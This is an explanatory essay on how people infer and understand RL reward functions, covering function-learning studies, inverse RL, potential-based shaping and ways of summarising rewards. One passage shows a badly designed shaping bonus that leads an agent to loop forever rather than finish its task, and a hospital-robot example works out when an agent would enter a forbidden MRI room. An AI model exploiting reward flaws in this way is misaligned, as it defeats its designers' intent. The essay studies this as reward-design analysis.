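The two colour rewards have different ranges, which affects the pooled model. If the blue values are evenly spread, a blank map of the continuous reward has a distortion of 0.083. A map of the eight-bin reward with the same distortion accounts for 82% of the variance. The pooled model predicts a feature ranking score of 0.28 for both, although the eight-bin map contains nearly everything a person needs and the blank map almost nothing. Dividing each distortion by the variance of its reward would put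 them on the same scale. The separate correlations don't have this problem because they use only rank order.

Averaging can also hide which colours are important under the eight-bin reward. If a map merges the bin worth 1 with the neighbouring bin worth −1, and they contain equally many colours, the region's average is 0. A participant would then rank those colours last in importance, when they belong at the top. Merging neighbours on the continuous scale never does this, so the eight-bin reward is at a disadvantage in the test whenever a map groups colours by their position on the blue scale. This is a drawback of a jump that crosses zero, but asking participants which colours were good and which were bad would measure it more directly.

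The surveys also did not measure how much harder jumps tend to make a reward to remember or describe. On a grid without a pattern, it takes about three times as many bits to tell someone which 11 cells form the better region. Participants had the map in front of them, so they didn't have to remember this information or pass it on. They could find square M's shade in the key and type a number, which takes no longer when the squares around M have different values. A person who learns a robot's reward in training and then walks into a warehouse without the map has to remember it.

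### A design that would settle the matter

No direct replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. A new experiment could start with the Manhattan grid and shuffled copies of it. Each region would keep the same cells after shuffling, so a reader who made no errors would get the same ranking score on the original map and its shuffled copy. Giving each participant a different shuffle would keep the result from depending on a single arrangement.

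A shuffle both adds jumps and destroys the pattern. A third version could reorder only the columns, for example to 1, 4, 0, 3, 2, which would keep part of the pattern because the best row would still be the same in every column. The average difference between neighbouring cells would be 0.45, about halfway between the original and a shuffled grid. If people did as well on this version as on the original, jumps alone would not be the problem.

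The colour survey could similarly compare the eight-bin reward with a copy whose eight values are sorted along the blue scale. This would separate the effect of the jumps from that of the repeated rises and falls. Showing each task square's value on the task grid would remove the extra translation step.

Half the participants should keep the map while they answer, and the other half should study it for a minute and then answer from memory. If continuity helps people only when they have to remember a map, the people answering from memory should do better on the original grid than on the shuffled one, and the people who keep the map should do about equally well on both.

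The questions also need to change. Participants could estimate the reward of individual squares and rank squares from best to worst instead of by importance. *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argues for measures based on what people do, because ratings of confidence or understanding capture only their opinions. The estimates and rankings would be measures of this kind, and the workload questionnaire could remain as a separate measure of effort.

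Asking people to rank several paths, rather than draw one, would make a correct answer harder to guess. There are 120 ways to order five paths, so a random guess would be completely right less than 1% of the time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of sets of possible paths with a reward function's ranking. It is meant to check whether a reward matches what a person wants, but it could also test whether someone has understood a reward that another person wrote.

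If participants still draw paths, the researchers should correct the scores for chance:

corrected score = (BD − chance) / (1 − chance)

The path on the Manhattan grid that scores 0.89 falls to 0.62 after this correction, and the average random path scores 0.

The analysis could extend the researchers' own models:

understanding ~ distortion × arrangement + (1 | participant) + (1 | map)

The arrangement term shows whether people understand one version better than another at the same distortion. Its interaction with distortion shows whether distortion reduces understanding more for one version than for another. The last two terms allow for differences between people and between maps.

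If everyone sees both versions, about 90 people in each memory condition would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations in their paired scores. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 200 per condition. The original 45 participants in each survey also answered questions about both kinds of reward, so Sanneman and colleagues could add a term for reward type to their existing models without recruiting anyone. With so few people, that analysis could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 or more, and the rewards it compared would still differ in several ways, but it would give the first direct estimate of whether people understood the continuous rewards better.

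## What people infer from partial evidence about a reward

Participants in the two surveys had a value for every square or colour, even if it was only the average of a region. A warehouse worker rarely has that much information about a robot's reward. An engineer might tell her the reward in a few situations, or she might see only what the robot does. She has to guess the rest based on what she expects, and the shape of the reward affects how often she is right.

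### The shapes people expect

Psychologists study this kind of guessing with function learning experiments. A participant sees a value of one quantity, guesses the matching value of another, sees the right answer, and repeats this until the guesses stop improving. In 1963, J. D. Carroll proposed that people tend to infer continuous relationships between the two quantities (summarised in Brunswik Society, 2022). In his theory, they start with a general form, such as a combination of simple curves, and adjust its parameters to fit the examples.

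*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews later experiments. Carroll's participants learned straight lines and quadratic curves better than random pairings of values, the one-dimensional equivalent of the random grid. People learn rising lines more easily than falling ones, and both more easily than curves that change direction. In one experiment, by Byun, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic and 0.68 for a function that repeatedly rises and falls. In another, it was 0.15 for a straight line and 0.39 for a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and the closest to a step of the functions compared.

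None of these functions had a jump, so the errors are only indirect evidence about discontinuous rewards. But they suggest that the eight-bin colour reward would be hard to learn from examples, because it changes direction several times and also jumps.

Lucas and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of an ideal learner who expects some functions more than others. The model uses Gaussian processes, which predict the value at a new point from known values, giving more weight to similar points. The learner considers four kinds of function (rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and other smooth curves) and gives them starting weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01. Before the learner sees any examples, rising lines have a probability of about 88%, and the other smooth curves about 0.1%. Lucas and colleagues chose these weights to reflect which functions people find hard, so they are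 assumptions that fit the data, not measurements of what people believe.

The driving reward with a flat speeding penalty shows how such expectations can mislead people. On a straight, empty road, the reward is 5.9 per step at 6 m/s and −0.1 at 10 m/s. Someone who knows only these two values and draws a line between them would expect about 3.1 at 7.9 m/s and 2.8 at 8.1 m/s. The true values are 7.8 and −2.0. She would think that speeding up from 7.9 to 8.1 m/s hardly matters, when it lowers the reward by 9.8 per step.

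A continuous reward can also mislead her. Along the row of the Manhattan grid that contains the peak, the rewards are 0.67, 1.00, 0.67, 0.34 and 0.01. If she knows only the two end cells and draws a straight line between them, she will guess about 0.5 for the peak, half its true value. If she knows the peak and the last cell instead, she will get both cells between them exactly right. Guessing in straight lines works when the reward doesn't bend or jump between the examples she has.

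The effect of people's expectations can also build up as they pass information on. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky in which each participant learned from the previous participant's answers. The chains started with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points, and all tended towards a rising line. If workers taught each other a robot's reward only by giving examples, a jump might disappear too. But the experiments used quantities with no stated meaning, and workers who know that the jump corresponds to a collision have a good reason to remember it.

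### Learning a function in pieces

People can learn functions with breaks in them. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004), in *Population of Linear Experts*, studied knowledge partitioning, where a person keeps separate pieces of knowledge that may contradict each other. In their first experiment, as Lucas and colleagues describe it, participants learned from points on two line segments with the same slope but different heights, separated by a gap. Many participants' predictions inside the gap matched one line on some trials and the other line on others.

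The speeding penalty has this structure. If we ignore everything but speed, the reward is the speed minus 0.1 up to 8 m/s, and the speed minus 10.1 above it. A person who has seen the values at 4, 6, 10 and 12 m/s could recognise that they lie on two parallel lines. She would then guess that the value at 9 m/s is either 8.9 or −1.1, and the correct value is −1.1. She understands the shape of the reward much better than someone who draws a single line through the values, but she still doesn't know where the jump is. If she asked for the value at the midpoint of the remaining gap each time, she would need six more values to locate the jump to within 0.1 m/s.

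Lucas and colleagues had data from only 12 participants, four from each of three experiments. In the first experiment, only two of the four switched abruptly from one line to the other. A model based on a single smooth function couldn't reproduce this, so they added the possibility that different points follow different functions, with fewer functions being more likely. They point out that unseen causes often produce such breaks in everyday life. For example, pressing the accelerator of a hybrid car has a different effect when the combustion engine is running.

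A label for each piece can help. In another study in their review, firefighters learned two relationships between wind, slope and the speed of a fire, and used one or the other depending on whether the fire was an ordinary forest fire or one that a crew had lit to contain such a fire. In *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) found something similar in two experiments on sorting objects into categories. Many participants used a context cue to decide which of two partial rules to apply, although the cue didn't predict the category by itself. What they knew in one context had no effect on what they did in the other.

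That independence could be a problem for someone working with a robot. If the robot's penalty for closeness changes when the robot enters a loading bay, she may learn both versions easily. But if the penalty is the same everywhere and she learned it separately in each place, correcting her mistake about the aisle might not correct the same mistake about the loading bay.

The order of learning matters too. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths, 2000), some people first learned to rely on a fairly accurate but imperfect predictor. When the researchers then revealed a more complicated relationship that would have allowed perfect answers, these people were unable to switch to it. People who saw that relationship at the beginning adopted it. "Faster is better" is a fairly accurate predictor of the driving reward below 8 m/s, so a passenger should probably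 hear about the limit before she learns that rule.

### Two similar colours with opposite outcomes

The clearest parallel to a jump in a colour reward comes from learning about electric shocks. *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*, by Lee, Lovibond and colleagues, describes a task in which an aqua rectangle leads to a shock and a slightly greener one doesn't. Participants then predict whether other colours will lead to a shock. Some go by similarity and expect a shock from colours that look like the aqua one. Others learn a relationship, such as "bluer colours are more likely to give a shock", and apply it to colours they haven't seen.

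The eight-bin reward drops from 0.5 to −0.5 at a blue value of 0.125. A person who learns a relationship from two colours, one on either side of that jump, might conclude that less blue is better. She would then expect a blue value of 0.55 to be worse than one of 0.2, but the reward is 1 at 0.55 and −0.5 at 0.2. Going by similarity is safer in this case, because a person who does so would do well near the two examples and have little idea about the rest of the scale.

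If a reward fell steadily as blue increased, the relational rule would be right everywhere and similarity would be the weaker strategy. The same strategy can therefore help or harm a person depending on the reward, and two examples on either side of a jump do not show her whether the reward changes steadily or jumps.

### Searching smooth and rough grids

Function learning experiments usually give people the examples to learn from, but Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, let people choose their own. Participants searched for rewards among up to 121 options and had far too few choices to try them all, but neighbouring options tended to have similar rewards. Across the tasks, a Gaussian process model that added a bonus for uncertain options best described how people searched. In an earlier paper on the grid version of the task,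 Wu and colleagues reported that people did better in smooth environments than in rough ones.

The 2018 experiments also showed that people tend to undergeneralise, meaning they act as if rewards far apart are less alike than they are. The researchers found that this sometimes helps. Someone who generalises over short distances learns less from each example when the reward is smooth, but a jump in the reward misleads her about fewer cells.

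In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues tested whether people adjust how far they generalise. In three online experiments, 274 people played truffle farmers with 30 digs on each 15×15 grid. They visited 8 or 16 grids in each of two forests, one where the grids were always smooth and one where they were always rough.

The researchers set the smoothness with a length scale, λ. Before scaling, the correlation between the rewards of two cells a distance d apart is

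exp(−d²/(2λ²))

The rewards of cells four steps apart in a straight line have a correlation of 0.97 in the smooth setting (λ = 16) and 0.14 in the rough setting (λ = 2). A participant who finds a cell worth 40 points more than average should therefore expect a cell four steps away to be about 39 points above average in the smooth forest, but only about 5 in the rough forest.

People did generalise further in the smooth forest. They also opened more new cells there and dug closer to cells that had already given high rewards. At the end of the third experiment, participants saw grids with only two cells open and predicted the reward in a third. Two cells aren't enough to tell whether a grid is smooth, but participants had learned what kind of reward to expect in each place, and their predictions stayed closer to the value of the nearest open cell when the background was the smooth forest.

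Not everyone made this adjustment. Estimates of how far people generalised fell into two clusters, and Goetmaeckers and colleagues suggest that one group may have treated both forests as the same. The estimates for individuals were also rather unreliable. People who generalised more in the smooth forest tended to earn slightly less (a correlation of −0.21), so adjusting in the right direction didn't guarantee a better result.

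These experiments support the idea that people learn a smooth reward more easily from samples, but even their "rough" rewards are much smoother than the discontinuous rewards of Sanneman and colleagues. With λ = 2, the rewards of adjacent cells have a correlation of 0.88. On the random grid the correlation is zero, so the best guess for an unseen cell is the average reward.

Options can be close in features other than location. The 129 participants in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* searched an 8×8 grid and a set of 64 striped patches, where patches with similar tilts and stripes had similar rewards. The patch task resembles a robot reward based on speed or load more than the grid task does.

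### Finding a narrow pit

Random samples are a poor way to find a small hazard. In the earlier map of 100 cells, one cell is worth −1 and the rest are worth 0. A person who learns the rewards of ten cells chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding the hazard. Otherwise she sees ten zeros and will reasonably conclude that every cell is worth 0.

If the reward instead rises from −1 at the hazard to 0 in steps of 0.25 per cell, and the hazard is at least three cells from any edge, then 25 cells are worth −0.25 or less. Ten random samples include at least one of them 95% of the time. A sample like that may not show her the worst cell, but she will know that something is wrong nearby and can ask about the surrounding cells.

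A person who is told about a reward threshold may not need to discover it. Schulz and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments, one on a line and one on a grid, in which people searched for rewards while avoiding any option that gave less than a set amount. People changed how they explored to allow for the danger, but the same learning model still described how they predicted rewards. They seem to have learned a smooth function and applied the safety rule on top of it. A person could treat a robot's collision penalty in much the same way, by learning how the reward varies gradually and remembering the penalty as an exception.

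### Reasoning from actions to rewards

Most people who meet a robot never see a reward value. They see it turn left, or wait, and work out what it must be trying to do. Researchers often model this with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The middle term is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had a given reward. The last term is how likely the observer thought that reward was beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning programs do the same calculation, usually to infer a person's goals from her behaviour.

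Suppose a robot loses 1 point of reward for each step and an unknown number of points for crossing a patch of mud. If it drives through the mud when going around would take four extra steps, the mud penalty is at most 4. If it later goes around a patch when that takes two extra steps, the penalty is at least 2. Watching it face more detours of these two lengths wouldn't narrow the range, because a robot with a mud penalty of 2.5 would make the same choices as one with a penalty of 3.5.

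Inverse reinforcement learning programs can learn more from a demonstration when the demonstrator intends to teach. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models (2021)* reviews research that compares people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. A robot can similarly choose what to show a person if its designers have a good enough model of how that person will interpret it.

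Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used a simulated self-driving car whose reward was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. A program searched 21,216 traffic situations for those from which a person could best learn the weights by seeing how the car behaved.

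The choice of examples depends on how the learner is assumed to reason. A perfect learner rules out any set of weights under which the observed path isn't the best, and a single example was enough for her. Real people can't judge paths so exactly, so Huang and colleagues tried five approximate models. In the one that worked best, the learner rules out a set of weights only if the best path under those weights would be visibly far from the path she saw.

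The researchers tested these models on 191 people, of whom 161 passed an attention check. After watching the examples, each participant saw six new situations and chose which of four paths best matched the car's style in each. The score was the participant's confidence, from 1 to 7, made negative if the choice was wrong. People who saw examples chosen with the best approximate model scored higher than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect learner (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked that model because it had done best of the five, and a simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

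When the car has to merge into a lane where another car is driving, it can speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind. How well participants did depended on whether they had seen both behaviors. Showing more examples didn't help by itself (r = 0.03). Participants who saw only one behavior did worse on tests of the other than participants who had seen neither. They assumed that the car always did what they had seen it do.

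Huang and colleagues then made sure that the examples covered every strategy. In a test with 63 more people, combining the best model with full coverage beat randomly chosen situations (p = 0.049). Neither was enough alone. The evidence is thin, since this p-value is also uncorrected, but it is easy to see why coverage might help. A person who has only seen a car brake and merge behind others has no reason to expect it to accelerate.

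*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) presents a method for choosing demonstrations of a robot's behaviour that differ from what a person probably expects, given what they already believe. Someone who thinks mud is terrible will expect the robot to make a long detour around it, so seeing the robot drive straight through will change their mind more than it would for someone who thought mud harmless. The paper also proposes a measure of how hard it is to predict the robot's behaviour in a new place, which correlated with both people's performance and their confidence.

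Demonstrations chosen this way improved people's predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a reward with jumps, if the difficult cases are the ones near a jump and a wrong guess there has serious consequences. It may not be worthwhile for a worker who mostly needs to know that the robot will continue down the aisle.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

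However well someone chooses the demonstrations, some differences between rewards don't affect what an agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, or potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount rate. The agent's best policy doesn't change. Designers use this to give a learning agent hints along the way, and the technique is known as potential-based shaping.

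It works because the additions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but discounting multiplies it by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Continuing in this way leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does afterwards. (If the task ends at a goal, the goal's potential has to be 0, or the last term won't vanish.)

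Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent can move left or right or wait, the discount rate is 0.9, and the task ends when the agent reaches cell 4. The original reward is 1 for entering cell 4 and 0 for everything else. Let the potentials of the five cells be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0. Adding the shaping term gives:

| Move | Goal-only reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
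| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 to 4 (goal) | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.34 |

The first reward is zero until the last step and then jumps to 1. The second increases by less than 0.1 with each step forward. With either reward, the agent's best plan is to walk right.

Starting from cell 0, that plan gives a discounted total of 0.729 under the goal-only reward and 0.629 under the gradual one. The difference is 0.1, the potential of cell 0. If the agent steps to cell 1 and back to cell 0 before following the plan, the totals are 0.590 and 0.490. The detour lowers the total by 0.139 under both rewards.

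This also means that watching an imperfect agent wouldn't help, as long as the chance of each mistake depends only on how much long-run value it loses. Watching the agent learn isn't enough either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial estimates from the potential. So an observer who sees the agent head for the goal unusually early can't tell whether it has a gradual reward or started with good estimates.

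The two rewards make the observed actions equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the observer's beliefs about which one is correct don't change. If she thought a gradual reward nine times as likely as a goal-only one, she will still think so after watching a thousand trips down the corridor. So if people bring the expectation of smoothness from function learning to behaviour, no amount of watching would change it. But it isn't certain that they do. Someone who sees a neighbour walk to a café probably thinks of the café as the goal, rather than imagining a reward that builds up along the way.

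Gradual rewards that don't come from a potential can change behaviour. Suppose a designer adds 0.3 for every step to the right but forgets to subtract anything for steps to the left. From cell 3, entering the goal earns 1.3 and ends the task. Going back to cell 2 and forward again forever earns a discounted total of about 1.42, so the agent never finishes. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this sort to such bonuses. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only added terms that come from a potential are guaranteed to be safe.

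### What a different task can show

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much of a reward an ideal learner could recover from each kind of evidence. Often several rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data. They work out exactly which rewards remain possible after expert demonstrations or comparisons between paths, and whether the remaining uncertainty matters for a given purpose. Uncertainty about shaping is harmless for predicting the same agent in the same environment, but a person who needs to know whether the reward jumps has to resolve it.

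Earlier work that Skalse and colleagues cite found that combining behaviour from several tasks can help an observer infer the reward. Whether it helps depends on which rewards the observer is trying to tell apart. Suppose the agent in the corridor collects a reward at every step that depends only on its cell, and that it can stay at the goal. One candidate reward gives the five cells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and another gives them 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Under both, the agent goes to cell 4 and stays there.

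Then someone shuts a door between cells 3 and 4. An agent with the sharp reward gains nothing by moving, while an agent with the gradual reward walks to the door and waits, because cell 3 is now the best place it can reach. A single demonstration is therefore enough to tell the two rewards apart.

The same method fails for the rewards in the table, because with the door shut, neither agent prefers any plan to any other. The goal-only reward makes every plan worth 0. Under the shaped reward, walking from cell 0 to the door earns 0.41, but waiting there loses 0.07 per step, for a discounted total of 0.51. The net result is −0.1, the same as for waiting in cell 0 forever.

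It helps a great deal to know that a reward depends only on the state. If the agent can stay where it is, the only shaping that keeps a reward in this form is adding the same constant to every cell, which doesn't change its shape. Someone who can't rule out rewards for individual moves needs other evidence, and could ask which of two short stretches earns more reward. The goal-only reward gives the same value to moving from cell 0 to 1 and from cell 2 to 3, while the shaped reward gives them 0.08 and 0.23.

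### A smooth reward can change a route suddenly

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and infer a jump in the reward where there isn't one. For example, a robot might have to pass a person standing in a corridor 3 m wide. Its reward falls smoothly as it gets closer to her or to a wall, so it drives through the middle of the wider gap. If she stands 1.45 m from the left wall, the robot passes on her right, 2.23 m from that wall. If she moves 10 cm to the right, it passes 0.78 m from the left wall, so its path shifts by 1.45 m.

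The reward of each route changes only slightly as she moves. At some point the second-best route becomes the best, and the robot switches. The reward it can collect still changes smoothly, even though its route changes abruptly.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, none of the five features in the car's reward contains a jump, but the car's behaviour still split into merging in front and merging behind. A passenger who saw it brake in one situation and accelerate in a nearly identical one might well suspect a hidden rule about the other car's speed. The same reward would explain both actions, because a small difference between the situations can change which action scores higher.

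One way to tell a switch between two good routes from a real jump in the reward is to look at how much the agent would lose by taking the other route. The loss is tiny near a switch and large near a jump, such as the edge of a collision. Behaviour alone doesn't show this loss, but an engineer with access to the reward could calculate it, and a person could learn something about it by blocking the preferred route and seeing how far the agent will go to avoid the other one.

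### Thresholds the agent stays away from

A jump in the reward affects behaviour only where the agent has a reason to get close to it. A car in traffic moving at 5 m/s behaves the same whether the penalty for exceeding 8 m/s is zero or very large.

Even on an open road, the shape of the penalty can be hard to infer. Suppose the car earns 1 for each metre per second of speed, can reach 15 m/s, and loses a flat 10 whenever it exceeds the limit. It will drive just under 8 m/s. If the penalty is instead the earlier squared one, multiplied by 320, the best speed is 8.1 m/s. To a passenger, both cars seem to keep to the limit.

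If the reward for each metre per second rises from 1 to 5, the car with the squared penalty speeds up to 8.5 m/s. The car with the flat penalty speeds up to 15 m/s, where it gets 75 − 10 = 65 per step instead of 40. Its penalty doesn't grow with speed, so once it incurs the penalty, going faster only increases its reward. A person who had watched the cars only at the lower reward would have predicted the same modest change for both, and would have been dangerously wrong about the car with the flat penalty.

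Collision penalties are harder still to infer, because a competent agent avoids collisions. If a robot loses 0.1 per step and can get around an obstacle with two extra steps, it will make the detour whether the collision penalty is 0.5 or 20. The demonstration shows only that the penalty is more than 0.2. To distinguish between the two penalties, someone would have to watch the robot where the shortest detour takes, say, 50 extra steps and so loses 5. A robot with the smaller penalty would then hit the obstacle, so this demonstration is better run in simulation.

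## Ways of communicating a reward and the shapes they suit

Someone who knows an agent's reward can explain it to people so that they don't have to guess it. The explanation might be a list of weights, a map, a set of rules or a sentence, and some of these convey gradual changes in reward better than jumps.

Take a robot that delivers supplies around a hospital floor measuring 20 m by 20 m. It prefers to keep its distance from people, and it must never enter the MRI room, where the magnet could drag it into the scanner. Suppose that in each step the robot moves up to 1 m and receives

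R = −0.1 − closeness − 50 × (1 if it is in the MRI room, otherwise 0)

Closeness is 1 when the robot touches the nearest person and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 3 m. The task ends when the robot makes its delivery, and the discount rate is 0.99. A 1 m step changes closeness by at most 0.33, while a step through the door of the MRI room changes the reward by 50.

### Lists of weights

A full list of weights is exact whatever the shape of the reward. Here the weights are 0.1 for each step, 1 for closeness and 50 for the MRI room. But the weights don't show which features are gradual, because the shape is in the features' definitions. A nurse who reads "closeness 1, MRI room 50" might think that both penalties are all-or-nothing, or that the robot is penalized for passing near the room. The list also needs to include each feature's range and whether it changes gradually or switches on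 and off.

An engineer can use the exact numbers to check whether the robot would "never" enter the MRI room. Outside the room, it can lose up to 1.1 per step, or a discounted total of 110 if this continues forever. That is more than the 50 it would lose for one step inside, so entering could sometimes be the better plan. If a crowd trapped the robot against the door and stayed half a metre away, waiting could lose about 93, so the robot would step inside if one step there let it get past the crowd. Any penalty above 110 would rule this out.

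A list can also expose mistakes that the robot's past behaviour doesn't reveal. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes a self-driving car that learned its reward from examples in which dogs always crossed the road with a person. Several rewards fit these examples equally well. When someone asks the car to explain its reward for a person walking two dogs, it gives a weight of 0.5 to the combination but only 0.15 to dogs. From these weights, a reader can see that the car might not stop for a dog on its own.

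In their method, a critic approves or rejects such explanations, or picks the better of two, and the program discards the rewards that don't fit. If the reward is linear in its features, the number of randomly generated pairs the critic has to rank to remove x% of the ambiguity is

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

Seven pairs are therefore enough to remove 99%. This assumes that the critic always ranks them correctly.

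One way to communicate a reward is to give its slope, which is how much the reward would change if a feature changed slightly. For a linear reward, the slope for each feature is its weight. An engineer who instead measured the slope with respect to the robot's position would miss the jump at the edge of the MRI room, because the slope is zero both inside the room and just outside it. Near a person, the slope is 0.33 per metre. A map of these slopes would highlight the area around each person and leave the room blank.

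### Leaving features out

A shorter list is easier to remember, but the designer has to decide which features to drop. One method is to keep the features that account for most of the reward recorded in the robot's log. In a normal week, the robot never enters the MRI room, so the feature for entering it is zero at every step and this method would drop it. The shorter list would still predict the robot's past rewards perfectly, but it would omit the most important rule for the robot to follow.

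Ranking features by weight keeps the room feature, but the ranking depends on the features' units. Suppose the designer had measured closeness in centimetres, from 0 at 3 m to 300 at contact. Its weight would be 0.0033 instead of 1, which would rank it below time, which has a weight of 0.1, although the reward would be the same. Multiplying each weight by the range of its feature avoids this, giving 50 for the room, 1 for closeness and 0.1 for time in either unit.

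This ranking treats a gradual penalty as if the robot always incurred the maximum, which may overstate the penalty because most of the robot's steps might be more than 3 m from anyone. Still, these are the right two features to describe if someone can hear about only two.

### Maps and rules

A map can show the MRI room exactly, as a region bounded by its walls. The gradual penalty is harder to draw because it depends on where people are, so the map is out of date as soon as somebody moves.

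A large jump can also cause the summary to leave out the gradual part of the reward. Suppose the room measures 4 m by 5 m, which is 5% of the floor, and one person is standing well away from it. Separating the room from everything else removes 99.99% of the variance in the reward, so under an objective based on squared error, adding a region around the person would improve the summary very little. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where averaging hid a small hazard.

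The next table compares several summaries of this floor, leaving out the constant 0.1.

| Summary | Numbers to remember | Largest error in the MRI room | Largest error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole floor | 1 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| The room, and everywhere else | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The room, three 1 m bands around the person, and everywhere else | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| "Falls steadily from 1 at contact to 0 at 3 m; 50 in the MRI room" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

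The three bands have values of −0.83, −0.5 and −0.17. They keep the error small but add jumps of 0.33 at 1 m and 2 m that the real reward doesn't have.

Rules with thresholds have the same strengths and weaknesses. A decision tree could first test whether the robot is in the MRI room, then whether the nearest person is within 1 m, 2 m or 3 m. One test describes the room exactly, but the distance thresholds turn the slope into steps, and keeping the error within 0.05 would take ten bands. Unlike a map, a rule about "the nearest person" remains correct when people move.

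A designer who wants people to read the reward as a tree can have the agent learn it as a tree from the start. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), Bewley and Lecue describe a program that infers such a tree from preferences between examples of behaviour. The program learned compact rewards that matched the intended ones in four environments.

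They also report two kinds of failure. When the program learned from a fixed set of examples, it could mistake something that accompanies good behaviour for its cause. A hospital robot might learn that dark corridors are good, for example, because corridors are dark when nobody is in them. A person reading the tree might notice an odd question such as "is the light off?", which would be much harder to find in a neural network. When the program learned while the agent was still exploring, it could settle on a reward too early.

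The tree is then an exact explanation, because it is the reward the agent uses, but its steps also affect what the agent does. With bands of 1 m, the robot has no reason to pass someone at 1.9 m rather than 1.1 m, since both distances earn −0.5. If the shorter route passes at 1.1 m, the robot will take it. People who want the robot to give them as much room as possible would be worse off with the more readable reward.

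### A smooth rule with named exceptions

The last summary in the table is exact and uses fewer numbers than the five-region map. Someone could explain it to a nurse as "within 3 m of you, the robot loses more reward the closer it gets, and being in the MRI room is 50 times as bad as touching someone". This form suits rewards that change gradually in most places and jump in a few, like the driving and navigation rewards described earlier.

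Stating a reward as a rule with exceptions works best when each exception has a familiar name. If a learned reward penalises an irregular patch of floor near the lifts for no obvious reason, a drawing would be clearer than a sentence. Stating a rule with exceptions doesn't help at all with the random grid, because every cell would be an exception.

### Naming a feature in plain language

Plain language can easily leave out the shape of a reward. "The robot keeps away from people" is true of this robot, but it would also be true of one that ignored everyone beyond half a metre or one that always stayed as far away as it could. "It never enters the MRI room" is clearer about the shape but doesn't give the size of the penalty.

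Comparing one loss with another can convey how large it is without listing the weights. If the robot passes 1 m from a standing person, it loses about 2.2 for closeness over five steps. Ignoring discounting, it would lose the same amount by taking 22 extra steps. The nurse could therefore be told that the robot will go up to about 22 m out of its way to avoid passing within a metre of someone.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* shows what can happen when an explanation names a feature but not its shape. Twelve people taught a robot arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it by hand. They knew from the start that it should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. The robot had not learned to handle one of these four features properly.

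The robot's program looks for such features by measuring how much they vary between demonstrations. If someone is careful to keep the mug upright, its angle is about the same every time. If the mug's distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it, so the robot asks. In the experiment with people, the researchers chose the feature themselves, so the explanation was always correct.

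Each participant gave demonstrations after all three kinds of request, three for each of two features. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones, trained a new reward and measured how much the true quality of its preferred paths changed. They scaled the change so that 1 equaled the full range of quality among the test paths.

| Request | Change in quality | Workload | People who preferred it |
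|---|---|---|---|
| No context | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| The robot acts out its current reward | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| The robot names the feature | 0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature did slightly better than each of the other requests (p < 0.001), but the improvement depended on how the program used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program treated the new demonstrations as mainly about that feature. Without this weighting, the result for named features fell to −0.017, about the same as for the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from using information about what the person was trying to show.

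The differences in workload and preference weren't significant either, but 12 people are too few to rule out moderate ones. Some participants liked seeing the robot's path because it gave them something definite to correct. But after watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature it had got wrong, whereas after hearing the feature's name, most said they had emphasised the right one.

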